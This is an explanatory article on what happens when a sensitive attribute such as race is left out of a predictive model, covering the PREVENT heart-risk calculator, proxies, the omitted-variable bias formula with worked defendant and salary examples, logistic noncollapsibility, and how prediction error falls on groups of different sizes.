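# Leaving a Sensitive Attribute Out of a Predictive Model: Omitted-Variable Bias, Proxies and Accuracy by Group

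## Why are sensitive attributes left out of predictive models?

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past records. It uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known about them, such as whether they will repay a loan or have a heart attack. Developers often leave out race, sex or another sensitive characteristic, even when including it would improve the prediction. They usually do this for moral or legal reasons. Other inputs that correlate with the missing characteristic can provide some of the same predictive information, but losing the rest causes error that affects groups differently.

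PREVENT, a heart-risk calculator now in use, was released by the American Heart Association in November 2023. It estimates the chance that an adult aged 30 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease will develop it within 10 or 30 years. Clinicians must enter age, sex, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, smoking, diabetes and current medication. According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, the calculator uses BMI to predict heart failure and does not use race. PREVENT replaces the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, which had different coefficients for Black and White patients.

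Doctors now use this score to decide on treatment. The new US cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT in place of the older equations (American College of Cardiology, *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia*, March 2026). It recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a 10-year risk of 5% or more, and describes them as reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion with the patient (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). Because these cut-offs are so close together, an error of two percentage points can change the advice a patient gets.

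PREVENT's designers had two reasons for leaving out race, and patient records can test only the second. The first concerns what a score conveys to the people who use it. Sadiya Khan, the cardiologist who chaired the committee behind PREVENT, argued in Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* that giving patients different care according to their race is "potentially harmful", because it presents race as a biological factor that determines risk. The second reason concerns accuracy. The American Heart Association holds that PREVENT's predictions closely match observed risk across racial and ethnic groups, which would make race-specific equations unnecessary.

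Some risk scores from other countries do account for ethnicity. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* compares PREVENT with SCORE2, a European score that applies multipliers for different ethnicities, and with a Singaporean score that keeps ethnicity as an input.

### Basic terms

The facts that go into a model are its *inputs*, and the thing it predicts is the *outcome*. At the *training stage*, developers use records with known outcomes to choose a weight for each input, so that the model's predictions come close to those outcomes. At the *prediction stage*, someone enters the inputs for a new person whose outcome is not yet known, and the model produces a score. Turning that score into a decision is a separate step. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes how a threshold converts a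 score between 0 and 1 into a yes or a no.

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, sex or age, that under law or policy should not drive a decision. An *aware model* takes it as an input. A *blind model*, sometimes called "unaware" or, in medicine, "race-free", does not use it in training or prediction. It helps to name the attribute a model is blind to, since PREVENT is blind to race but has separate equations for women and men. A decision can also depend on the attribute even when the score is blind to it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a correction that keeps the trained score unchanged and sets different thresholds for different groups, so whoever applies it has to know each person's group when making the decision.

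A *proxy* is an input correlated with the sensitive attribute, so it can carry some of the attribute's predictive information. A person's name is an obvious proxy for sex or ethnicity. One of PREVENT's optional inputs, an index of social deprivation based on zip code, is also a proxy. The term describes a statistical relationship, not anyone's intentions or whether the input belongs in the model on its own merits. Deprivation, for example, may well both damage the heart and correlate with race. Some proxies are hard to foresee. Charpentier retells a case from 2015 in which Noah Deneau searched anonymized New York taxi records for drivers who were inactive at Muslim prayer times, and quickly found four who fitted the pattern.

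### Fairness through unawareness

Computer scientists usually call the omission of a sensitive attribute *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if its decision process does not explicitly use protected attributes. This can be checked from the list of inputs alone, which probably explains part of the appeal. But because any function of the remaining inputs satisfies the definition, it does not limit how wrong the predictions can be for anyone.

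The phrase "fairness through unawareness" comes largely from critics of the idea. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) included a catalog of ways to discriminate, and described one of them as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. By October 2016, Hardt and colleagues were writing "fairness through unawareness", in quotation marks, and calling it ineffective. The newer wording is probably a play on the 2011 title. A few months later, *Counterfactual Fairness* gave it a formal definition and linked it to *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, in which Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had asked which inputs people consider fair to use. The label is still used, with small variations. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) write "fairness under unawareness" and reserve it for deliberate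 omission, as opposed to cases where the data are missing or unavailable.

The critics are concerned about *redundant encoding*, meaning that other inputs, alone or in combination, can reveal the attribute that the developer removed. Redlining is a familiar example, in which a lender refuses service to a neighborhood because its residents are people of color or poor. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, reports that machine-learning researchers widely consider unawareness (omitting the attribute) naive. That judgment seems right if omission is meant to guarantee against discrimination, but it does not follow that omission is always a mistake. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, cite work in which a blind approach succeeds at specific tasks. Several of the reasons people give for omission would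 also hold even if the other inputs fully revealed the attribute.

### Reasons for leaving the attribute out

The most direct reason is legal. In US law, *disparate treatment* means basing a decision explicitly on a protected attribute or discriminating intentionally. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that people often believe unawareness, or leaving the attribute out, avoids it. The doctrine reflects a principle that legal scholars call anti-classification, which holds that treating people differently by protected attribute is itself discriminatory. A rival principle, anti-subordination, holds that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires some attention to group membership. Xiang finds that US doctrine strongly prefers decisions that are blind to protected attributes.

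In 2019 the US housing department proposed protecting housing algorithms from claims of disparate impact (that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others) as long as their inputs included no protected attributes or close substitutes for them. The department removed the provision from its final rule in 2020. Fear of liability also leads companies to avoid collecting sensitive attributes, and US credit rules and European privacy law restrict their collection. As a result, developers who leave an attribute out of a model often can't check how the model performs for each group.

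In medicine, the worry is more about stigma and presenting race as biology. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, traces race correction to the 1850s, when Samuel Cartwright used the spirometer, a new device for measuring lung capacity, to support his claim that enslaved Black people had naturally weaker lungs. In 1999, a race coefficient entered the standard equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. It stayed in the 2009 version, and a consensus statement recommended dropping it only in 2021. The coefficient raised the estimates for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, mention the concern that such a model could lower Black patients' priority for a transplant.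 They also mention the risk of encouraging biological determinism and stigmatizing already marginalized people.

The AHA's announcement, *New tool brings big changes to cardiovascular disease predictions* (2023), argues that race is not a valid predictor because it is a social factor and not a biological one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the reply of the economist Charles Manski and his co-authors that a variable is useful for prediction if it is statistically associated with the outcome, whatever the reason for the association. The economists are right on this point, because a social category can predict heart disease if social conditions cause it. The case for leaving race out therefore has to rest on what using it would convey, or on evidence that the other inputs are enough.

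Public trust is the remaining reason, and the evidence on it is thin. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Manski discussed the claim that many patients are offended by the use of race in risk scores, but knew of no research showing what fraction of Americans are. He added that some of them might accept it if the health benefits were large enough. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a similar pattern in criminal justice. They asked 100 US online workers which facts about an offender were fair to use in predicting another crime. Only 21% considered race fair, compared with 95% for the number of prior offenses. The share who considered race fair rose to 42% when they were told to assume it would make the prediction more accurate, and fell to 17% when told to assume it would make Black people more likely to be rated high-risk. For a good number of respondents,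 then, the objection depended on the consequences of using race, though more than half objected even if it improved accuracy. The sample is small and may not represent the public, and people may expect different things of a court and a doctor.

### Gaps, weights and errors

People arguing about blind models often confuse three things: a gap between groups in average predictions, a change in the weight on some input, and predictions that are systematically wrong for a group. A model can show any one of these without the others.

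*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a model that kept race as an input. Within three years, 35.9% of the Black patients in the cohort had a cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of the White patients. An accurate model will therefore predict a higher average risk for Black patients, and this gap in predictions is not a sign of error. A model that gave every patient a risk of 25% would have no gap, but that prediction would be far too low for Black patients and somewhat too high for White patients.

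The weight on race suggests that the other inputs account for much of the 15-point difference. Among patients with the same values for every other input, the odds of an event were 1.12 times as high for Black patients, a difference of roughly 3 percentage points for a Black patient at average risk. This is the *direct effect*, the difference that an aware model predicts between people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. It is statistical and need not be causal. Deleting race from the formula without changing anything else would introduce a systematic error, making predictions for Black patients about 3 points too low.

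Normally, though, developers would retrain the model after dropping race, which would change the weights. An input that raises predicted risk and is more common among Black patients would tend to gain weight, and the omitted-variable formula gives the size of the increase. The extra weight would pull predictions for Black patients back up towards the right level, but it would also raise the prediction for every White patient with the same input. The change in weight alone doesn't determine whether a group's errors become larger or smaller.

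### Measuring accuracy for a group

A model's error for a group can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a model assigns a risk of either 20% or 60% to each of 20 people in group A and 20 people in group B, and a clinic offers treatment to everyone with a risk above 50%.

| Group | Predicted risk | People | People who have the illness | Offered treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
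| A | 20% | 10 | 2 | No |
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 20% | 15 | 3 | No |
| B | 60% | 5 | 3 | Yes |

*Calibration by group* means that among the members of each group whose predicted risk is p, a share p have the outcome. The model is exactly calibrated by group because 2 in 10 and 3 in 15 are both 20%, and 6 in 10 and 3 in 5 are both 60%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the illness whom the model places above the threshold. It is 75% in group A (6 of 8) and 50% in group B (3 of 6). *Specificity* is the share of people without the illness whom the model places below the threshold. It is 67% in group A (8 of 12) and 86% in group B (12 of 14). So although every predicted risk is correct, a sick person is more likely to go untreated in group B, and a healthy person is more likely to be treated unnecessarily in group A. The model classifies 15 of 20 people correctly in group B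 and 14 of 20 in group A.

This can happen with other numbers too. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general give the groups equal error rates.

Calibration can also fail without changing sensitivity or specificity, so a claim about accuracy for a group means little unless it names the measure. For example, adding 5 points to every prediction in group B raises the scores to 25% and 65%. The predictions are no longer calibrated, but the clinic treats exactly the same people. Coots and colleagues found something similar in diabetes screening, where a poorly calibrated blind model changed the recommendation for relatively few people.

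Two formulas can agree closely without being accurate. Mensah discusses a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam that compared the kidney equations with and without race. The two agreed almost perfectly on who had chronic kidney disease, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Yet the share of Ghanaian participants with an eGFR below 60, the usual cut-off, roughly doubled without race in the equation, from 1.4% to 2.9%. The diagnoses still agreed because they also count protein in the urine, which accounts for most cases and does not depend on the equation. The researchers did not follow the participants over time, so their results do not establish which equation better predicts who falls ill.

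Reports of a model's accuracy need to define the group as carefully as the measure. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* covers 542,848 adults and reports good calibration and discrimination for these populations overall. Discrimination here is the statistical term, meaning that people who go on to develop the disease tend to have higher scores than people who do not. Performance varied among Asian ethnic groups when the researchers analyzed them separately.

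## How does a missing attribute change the weights on the other inputs?

For *linear regression*, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs, a short formula gives the exact change in each remaining weight when developers retrain a model without a sensitive attribute. Statisticians sometimes call it Cochran's formula, and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces a special case to Ronald Fisher in 1925 and credits the general result to William Cochran in 1938.

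### Deriving the formula

Take an outcome Y, one ordinary input X and a sensitive attribute A. The aware model is

Y = b0 + b1·X + b2·A + e

where b0 is a constant, b1 and b2 are the weights, and e is the error, the part of Y that the model misses. Linear regression normally chooses the weights by *least squares*, which means making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If A is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, then b2 is the direct effect.

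Now use X to predict A, again by least squares:

A = c + d·X + v

The slope d is the change in the predicted value of A when X goes up by one unit, and v is the part of A that X cannot predict. X does not have to cause A. For example, knowing that someone was arrested can change a guess about their race, even though the arrest has no effect on their race.

Putting this expression in place of A in the aware model gives

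Y = b0 + b1·X + b2·(c + d·X + v) + e

and collecting the terms gives

Y = (b0 + b2·c) + (b1 + b2·d)·X + (e + b2·v)

This has the form of a blind model, with a constant, a weight on X and an error. It is also the least-squares blind model, because only the least-squares line leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with X. Both e and v meet these two conditions, so e + b2·v does too. The weight on X therefore moves from b1 to b1 + b2·d, and the difference, b2·d, is the omitted-variable bias.

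The blind model amounts to the aware model with A replaced by c + d·X, the best linear guess at A from X.

### One hundred defendants

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, illustrate the formula with an invented group of 100 people awaiting trial, 50 Black and 50 white. The model has to predict who will fail to appear in court. Its only ordinary input is whether the person has a prior criminal record, which is true of 8 in 10 Black defendants (40 people) and 3 in 10 white defendants (15 people). Fitting the model with and without race gives these weights:

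| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.038 | 0.111 |
| Prior record | 0.541 | 0.707 |
| Black | 0.330 | not used |

With race in the model, a prior record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing court, and being Black adds 33.0 points. When race is left out of the model, a prior record adds 70.7 points.

The formula accounts for the extra 16.6 points. Black defendants make up 40 of the 55 with a record (0.727) and 10 of the 45 without one (0.222). Because X has only two values here, the slope d is the difference between those shares, 0.505. Multiplying it by the direct effect gives 0.330 × 0.505 = 0.167, which matches the change in the weight apart from rounding. The constant also matches: 0.038 + 0.330 × 0.222 = 0.111.

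Learning that a defendant has a record raises the chance that the defendant is Black by about 51 points, and the aware model adds 33 points of risk if the defendant is Black. A blind model adds the product of these two numbers to the record's weight. Because a larger share of Black defendants have records, the heavier weight raises their average prediction more than that of the other group.

The slope d predicts race from a record. It is easy to confuse with the gap between the groups' rates of prior records, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is the slope for predicting a record from race. The two numbers are close in this example only because about half the defendants are Black and about half have records. Suppose instead that 1 defendant in 10 were Black, with the same rates of prior records in each group and the same weights in the aware model. Among 1,000 defendants, 80 of the 350 with a record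 would be Black (0.229), and 20 of the 650 without one (0.031). Then d would fall to 0.198, and leaving out race would raise the weight on a record by only 6.5 points, to about 0.606. The size of the shift therefore depends on the make-up of the population as well as the size of the direct effect.

### When the weight moves, and in which direction

Leaving out the attribute changes the weight on X only if b2 and d are both nonzero. If b2 is zero, the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once X is known. If d is zero, X is not linearly related to the attribute and cannot stand in for it. For example, even if race strongly predicted missed court dates, leaving it out would not change the weight on having a record if Black and white defendants had records equally often.

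When b2 and d are both non-zero, the shift has the same sign as b2 × d (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). The examples in this table are invented. In them, "miss court more often" and "earn less" compare people with the same value of X.

| Direct effect (b2) | Slope (d) | Weight on X | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Goes up | Black defendants miss court more often and more of them have a record, so the weight on a record rises |
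| Positive | Negative | Goes down | Black defendants miss court more often and fewer of them have a job, so the weight on having a job falls |
| Negative | Positive | Goes down | Immigrants earn less and have more education, so the weight on education falls |
| Negative | Negative | Goes up | Immigrants earn less and have less education, so the weight on education rises |

It makes no difference which group gets the value 1. Coding white defendants as 1 instead of Black defendants reverses the signs of both b2 and d, so their product stays the same.

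A downward shift gives a weight more influence if the weight is already negative. Having a job, for example, probably lowers the risk of missing court, so its weight is negative, and a downward shift makes it more negative. A shift can also change a weight's sign, if b2·d has the opposite sign to b1 and is larger in magnitude. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example in which Y rises with X inside each of two groups but falls with X once the groups are pooled, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

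The case with two negative signs comes from early work on algorithmic discrimination. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, applied the omitted-variable formula to data-driven decisions such as hiring, lending and parole. They argued that regulators' aim of preventing discrimination by algorithms conflicts with their aim of keeping the collection of personal data to a minimum. Without the sensitive attribute, developers cannot separate its effect from the effects of the inputs correlated with it.

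*A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum, 2016) noted that omitted-variable bias was already a familiar problem in linear models. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) points to an earlier framework from 2011, in which the economists Pope and Sydnor used the change in an input's weight to detect proxies in models that profile job seekers.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, put numbers to the argument. In her invented society, everyone earns a base of 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants then lose 500 because of prejudice. She lists ten people. The five immigrants average 4 years of education and the five natives 6.6. A regression of salary on education alone gives

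salary = 602 + 128 × education

The formula gives the same result. Each extra year of education lowers the predicted value of the immigrant variable by about 0.056, and −0.056 × −500 = 28, so the weight on education rises from 100 to 128. The blind model sets pay too low for people with little education, who are more often immigrants in this society.

Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the attribute "is likely to amplify discrimination", but whether it does depends on what the predictions are compared with. In her data, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average. The blind model predicts a gap of about 333, less than half the real one. If employers paid only for education, at 100 per year of schooling, the gap would be 260. The blind model therefore reproduces some of the prejudice in the original salaries but does not amplify it.

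### More data does not remove the shift

Collecting more records makes every weight less uncertain, but it does not shrink omitted-variable bias. The bias depends on b2 and d, which describe the population, and their estimates settle at the true values as the sample grows. Žliobaitė points out that the bias would remain even with infinitely many observations.

Copying each of the 100 defendants 1,000 times would give a data set of 100,000 people with the same shares of Black defendants, prior records and missed court dates. Without race in the model, the weight on a prior record would still be 0.707, but its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to limited data, would fall from 0.072 to about 0.002. A developer who looked only at the standard error would be more confident in the same shifted weight.

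### Why the weights need not be causal

The derivation of the omitted-variable bias formula used only the arithmetic of least squares, so the formula holds exactly for any data set and any choice of X and A, including choices that make no causal sense. A does not have to be a cause of the outcome, although textbooks often introduce omitted-variable bias as the problem of leaving out a true cause. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the result as "purely linear algebra", and Yang and Dobbie call the formula mechanical for the same reason.

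Few people would defend the weights in a risk score as causal. A prior record may partly reflect where the police patrol. People with a record may also be more likely to have unstable housing or lack transport, which could be the real reasons they miss a court date. If so, even the 0.541 in the aware model, which includes race, is not the effect of having a record. Removing race still changes that weight by exactly b2·d, so a developer cannot dismiss proxy effects on the grounds that the model was only meant to predict.

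### Is the shifted weight a mistake?

The word "bias" suggests that b1 is the right answer and b1 + b2·d is wrong. Econometricians, economists who estimate effects from data, would normally agree. Suppose a state is considering sealing old criminal records and wants to know how many more people would then appear in court. If the true effect of a record is 0.541, an estimate of 0.707 would exaggerate the benefit by almost a third.

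A forecaster instead wants to predict the outcome as well as possible from the inputs available. *Linear regression*, a textbook chapter, defines the *best linear predictor* as the linear function of an input that best predicts the outcome. Lecture slides by Cunningham treat the models with and without the extra variable as two such predictors, each with its own correct weight. If a forecaster knows whether a defendant has a record but not the defendant's race, the correct weight on the record is 0.707. The weights imply that 45 of the 55 defendants with a record miss court (82%), as do 5 of the 45 without one (11%), a difference of 70.7 points. Keeping the 0.541 weight and deleting the race term would give a predicted risk of 58% for people with a record, far below 82%.

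The best prediction available without race can still be worse than the prediction with race. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that adding a variable can never worsen a least-squares fit to the data used for training. In the defendants example, the model with race explains 57.6% of the variation in who misses court, and the one without explains 49.4%.

The shifted weight is the best one only for a population in which race and prior record are related as they were in the training data. Suppose a developer fits the blind model in the court where half the defendants are Black, then sells it to the court where 1 in 10 are. The best blind weight in the new court is 0.606, but the model uses 0.707, which partly reflects the racial make-up of the first court. The aware model's weights would still be right in the new court if record and race predict missed court dates in the same way in both places.

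Yang and Dobbie object to the shift for a legal reason largely unrelated to accuracy. They call the blind weight "contaminated", in a statistical sense, because 16.6 of its 70.7 points come from race. If the law forbids judging people by race, they argue, there is little reason for it to allow the same information to enter through a prior record. Their proposed corrections remove that part of the weight. This would make a forecaster's predictions less accurate, and an econometrician might not trust the remaining weight, so people who agree on the algebra can still disagree about whether the shift needs fixing.

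### Several inputs

Real models have more than one ordinary input. The formula extends easily: predict A from all the remaining inputs at once, and each input then has its own slope. With inputs X and Z, the two regressions are

Y = b0 + b1·X + b2·A + b3·Z + e

A = c + d1·X + d3·Z + v

and without A, the weight on X becomes b1 + b2·d1 and the weight on Z becomes b3 + b2·d3. Dufour (1979) derives the general version and notes that the second regression gives the best linear approximation to the missing variable from the ones that remain. The direct effect is spread across the inputs according to how much each contributes to that approximation.

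The slopes come from regressing the attribute on all the other inputs together, so an input's own correlation with the attribute does not alone determine whether its weight changes. Suppose race has a correlation of 0.4 with the number of past arrests and none with age, while age and arrests have a correlation of 0.5 because older people have had more time to be arrested. With every variable measured in standard deviations, the slopes are 0.53 for arrests and −0.27 for age. If the weight on race was 0.3, leaving race out raises the weight on arrests by 0.16 and lowers the weight on age by 0.08.

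The weight on age changes even though age is uncorrelated with race, because age becomes informative about race once the number of arrests is known. Of two people with five arrests each, the younger accumulated them faster and, in these figures, is more likely to belong to the group with more arrests. The weights on race-neutral inputs stay the same in Yang and Dobbie's equations only because they assume, for simplicity, that those inputs are also uncorrelated with the proxies. A developer who checks inputs one at a time for correlation with race could therefore miss some whose weights will change. Conversely, an input that is correlated with race may have a slope of zero, and so keep its weight, if the other inputs already supply all the information about race that it could add.

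### Logistic regression

Researchers often use *logistic regression* for risk scores that predict whether an event will happen, as many do. A weighted sum used directly as a probability can fall below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by using the weighted sum to predict the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each weight is then the logarithm of an odds ratio.

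The formula b1 + b2·d no longer holds exactly here. If X and A are correlated, leaving out A still shifts some of A's effect into the weight on X. But the weight can also change when X and A are independent, as long as A helps to predict the outcome. Statisticians call this *noncollapsibility*.

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an extreme example. Half the people receive a treatment at random, so treatment is unrelated to a background characteristic that strongly predicts the outcome. Among people who share the same value of that characteristic, treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. At one value it raises the probability from 4.7% to 33.2%, and at another from 88.1% to 98.7%. When the model omits the characteristic, the odds ratio for treatment drops to about 1.6, however large the sample. This happens because the outcome is nearly certain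 or nearly impossible for many people with or without treatment, so treatment raises the overall probability only from 50% to about 62%.

The effect always pulls the weight towards zero. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues explain it as a change of scale in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (2021). In linear regression, a new input reduces the unexplained variance by the amount it explains, so the total stays the same. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so a new input increases the total and moves the other weights away from zero. Removing that input shrinks them again.

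In practice the effect is usually much smaller than in the treatment example. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, constructs a population of 40,000 in which equal numbers of men and women are exposed to a hazard and 22.5% of the population falls ill. The odds ratio for the hazard is 2.50 after adjusting for sex and 2.43 without adjusting. Pearce considers such a difference trivial, and it almost disappears for rare diseases. It is more likely to matter when more than half the people in some subgroup have the outcome, as with the defendants with a record.

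Even so, noncollapsibility makes changes in logistic weights hard to interpret. Schuster and colleagues simulated 1,372 combinations of effects and sample sizes and found that the change in a weight could overstate or understate the part due to correlation. That part and the part due to noncollapsibility could even cancel out, so a developer who removes race from a logistic model and sees an input's weight stay the same cannot conclude that the input is not a proxy. Yang and Dobbie avoid the problem by using linear regression, although their outcome is binary.

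*Long Story Short* (2021) extends omitted-variable bias to machine-learning models in which one input has a weight and the others can enter in any form, including curves and interactions. Some models, such as large collections of decision trees, have no weights, but leaving out an attribute changes their predictions in a similar way. The best prediction without A is an average of the aware model's predictions for each possible value of A, weighted by how likely each value is given the person's other inputs. A flexible model can use combinations of inputs that a straight line would miss, so it may predict the attribute much more accurately than d alone would suggest.

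## How much of the group difference comes back, and where does the rest go?

When developers leave a sensitive attribute out of a model, part of its direct effect returns as a gap between the groups' average predictions, and the rest becomes error. In a linear model, the split depends only on the *R² of the attribute*, the share of the variation in the attribute that the other inputs can predict. It is 0 if those inputs don't help predict a person's group and 1 if they predict it perfectly. This is different from the model's own R², which is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains.

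### How the direct effect divides

Writing Â for the best linear guess at A from the other inputs, the blind prediction is

b0 + b1·X + b2·Â

Let "gap" mean the average among people with A = 1 minus the average among people with A = 0. The aware model's errors average zero in each group, so the real gap in outcomes is

b1·(gap in X) + b2

and the gap in the blind model's predictions is

b1·(gap in X) + b2·(gap in Â)

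The gap in Â equals R². For any variable, the gap between the two groups is its covariance with A (a measure of how far the two move together) divided by the variance of A. Since A = Â + v, and v is uncorrelated with Â, the covariance of Â with A is the variance of Â. The gap in Â is therefore the variance of Â divided by the variance of A, which is the definition of R².

Of the direct effect b2, the part b2·R² comes back as a gap between the groups' average predictions. The remainder, b2·(1 − R²), becomes a difference between their average errors. When R² is 0, the whole direct effect turns into error, and when R² is 1, the model makes the same predictions with or without the attribute.

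The size of each group determines how much of the error it bears. The blind model's errors still average zero over the whole population, so an underestimate for one group has to balance an overestimate for the other. If a share p of people have A = 1 and b2 is positive, then

- predictions for people with A = 1 are too low by b2·(1 − R²)·(1 − p) on average
- predictions for people with A = 0 are too high by b2·(1 − R²)·p on average

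With several ordinary inputs, nothing changes except that Â uses all of them.

### The defendants' average predictions

The example of 100 defendants has only one ordinary input, so R² is the slope d multiplied by the gap in X, or 0.505 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of the direct effect of 33 percentage points, about 8 come back as a gap in predictions, and about 25 become a gap in errors. Because the two groups are the same size, the average error for each is half of that gap, a little over 12 points.

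The average predictions confirm this. The last row is a benchmark that Yang and Dobbie call race-neutral. It keeps the weight of 0.541 on a prior record and treats everyone as if they were the same race.

| Average risk of missing court | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, and aware model | 80.0% | 20.0% | 60.0 points |
| Blind model | 67.7% | 32.3% | 35.4 points |
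| Race-neutral benchmark | 63.5% | 36.5% | 27.0 points |

Out of 50 Black defendants, 40 miss court, but the blind model predicts about 34. Out of 50 white defendants, 10 miss court, but the model predicts about 16.

People can therefore criticize the same blind model for having too wide a gap or too narrow a one. Yang and Dobbie compare it with the race-neutral benchmark and object that its gap is 8 points too wide. Someone who cares only about accuracy would compare it with actual outcomes and object that the gap is 25 points too narrow. Both calculations are correct, and raising R² would widen the model's gap, moving it closer to the actual gap but further from the benchmark.

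### The general rule

The split above relies on a linear model, but a more general rule applies to any model and any set of inputs. Take all the people who share the same inputs x. Let s be the share of them who belong to group 1, and let r1 and r0 be the risks of the two groups at x. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to give all these people one number, and the best number is their average risk:

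s·r1 + (1 − s)·r0

Subtracting the prediction from each group's risk gives the errors. The prediction is too low for group 1 by (1 − s)·(r1 − r0), and too high for group 0 by s·(r1 − r0). Each group's error is the other group's share at x multiplied by the difference in risk at x. With more than two groups, the best prediction is still the average of their risks, weighted by their shares.

For the defendants, x is simply whether someone has a record. Taking the aware model's predictions as the true risks gives these results:

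| | Share who are Black | Risk if Black | Risk if white | Blind prediction | Error for Black defendants | Error for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 73% | 91% | 58% | 82% | 9 points too low | 24 points too high |
| No record | 22% | 37% | 4% | 11% | 26 points too low | 7 points too high |

The errors average 12 points in each group, but they vary a lot within each group. They are largest for people whose records are unusual for their group, namely Black defendants without a record and white defendants with one. The blind model treats these people much like members of the other group, because most people with the same inputs belong to that group.

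### Why a small group bears a large error

In the earlier example of a court where only 1 defendant in 10 is Black, R² falls from 0.25 to 0.10, because even among people with a record, most are white. Less of the direct effect therefore comes back, and the error falls mostly on the smaller group.

| Out of 1,000 defendants | Number | Actually miss court | Blind model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 80 | 53 |
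| White | 900 | 180 | 207 |

The model underpredicts the number of missed court dates by 27 among Black defendants and overpredicts it by 27 among white defendants. On average, the predicted risk is 27 percentage points too low for Black defendants and 3 points too high for white defendants. When the groups were equal in size, both errors were about 12 points.

Overall accuracy can hide large errors for a small group. In the evenly divided court, adding race lets the model explain 8.2 percentage points more of the variation in missed court dates. In the court where 1 in 10 defendants are Black, the gain is only about 4.6 points, even though the average error for Black defendants is more than twice as large there. A developer who tests whether race "improves the model" may find little benefit simply because few people in the data belong to the affected group.

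The formula gives the size and direction of the error, but whether the error helps or harms someone depends on how the score is used. In these examples, underestimating a group's risk tends to favor that group, since a low score makes release more likely. In medicine, an underestimate may instead mean that patients miss out on treatment.

### When an input matters more in one group

The linear split assumes the attribute adds the same amount to everyone's risk. Often the inputs have different effects in different groups, which statisticians call an *interaction*. A blind model can then make systematic errors even if the groups have the same average risk and R² is zero.

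Suppose a blood test comes back high for half of women and half of men, and that the population contains equal numbers of each. The test is much more informative about women:

| Test result | Women's risk | Men's risk | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| High | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |

Women and men both have an average risk of 30%. The test result is unrelated to sex, so R² is 0, and sex has no direct effect in a linear model that includes it as a single extra term. Every prediction made without sex is wrong by 7.5 percentage points, even though the earlier formula implies that nothing is lost by leaving it out. Predictions are too high for women with a low result and too low for women with a high result, and the reverse is true for men. These errors cancel out within each sex, so an auditor who compared only average predictions with average outcomes would find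 no problem.

Group size affects the errors here too. If only 1 person in 10 were a man, the blind predictions would be 11.5% and 48.5%. They would be wrong by 13.5 points for men and 1.5 points for women, because the model would mostly reflect how the test works in women.

To fix this, the model needs a different weight on the test for each sex, or separate equations for women and men like those in PREVENT. Adding sex as a single term would not fix it.

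### Richer inputs and more flexible methods

Adding an input to a linear model never lowers the R² of the attribute in the training data, and can raise it even if that input is uncorrelated with the attribute. In the earlier example with age and arrests, arrests alone give an R² of 0.16, and adding age raises it to 0.21. With dozens or hundreds of inputs, these increases can accumulate.

A more flexible learning method can also raise R² without any new inputs. In a hypothetical population with equal numbers of blue and red borrowers, 40% of blue borrowers have low incomes, 20% have middle incomes and 40% have high incomes. For red borrowers the figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. A straight line fitted to these data shows no relationship between income and group, so the linear R² is 0. Blue borrowers make up two-thirds of the people at either extreme and a quarter of those in the middle, so a method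 that can treat each income level separately has an R² of 0.17. If blue borrowers were 6 percentage points more likely to default than red borrowers with the same income, the linear blind model would predict the same average risk for both groups, while the flexible one would predict a gap of 1 point.

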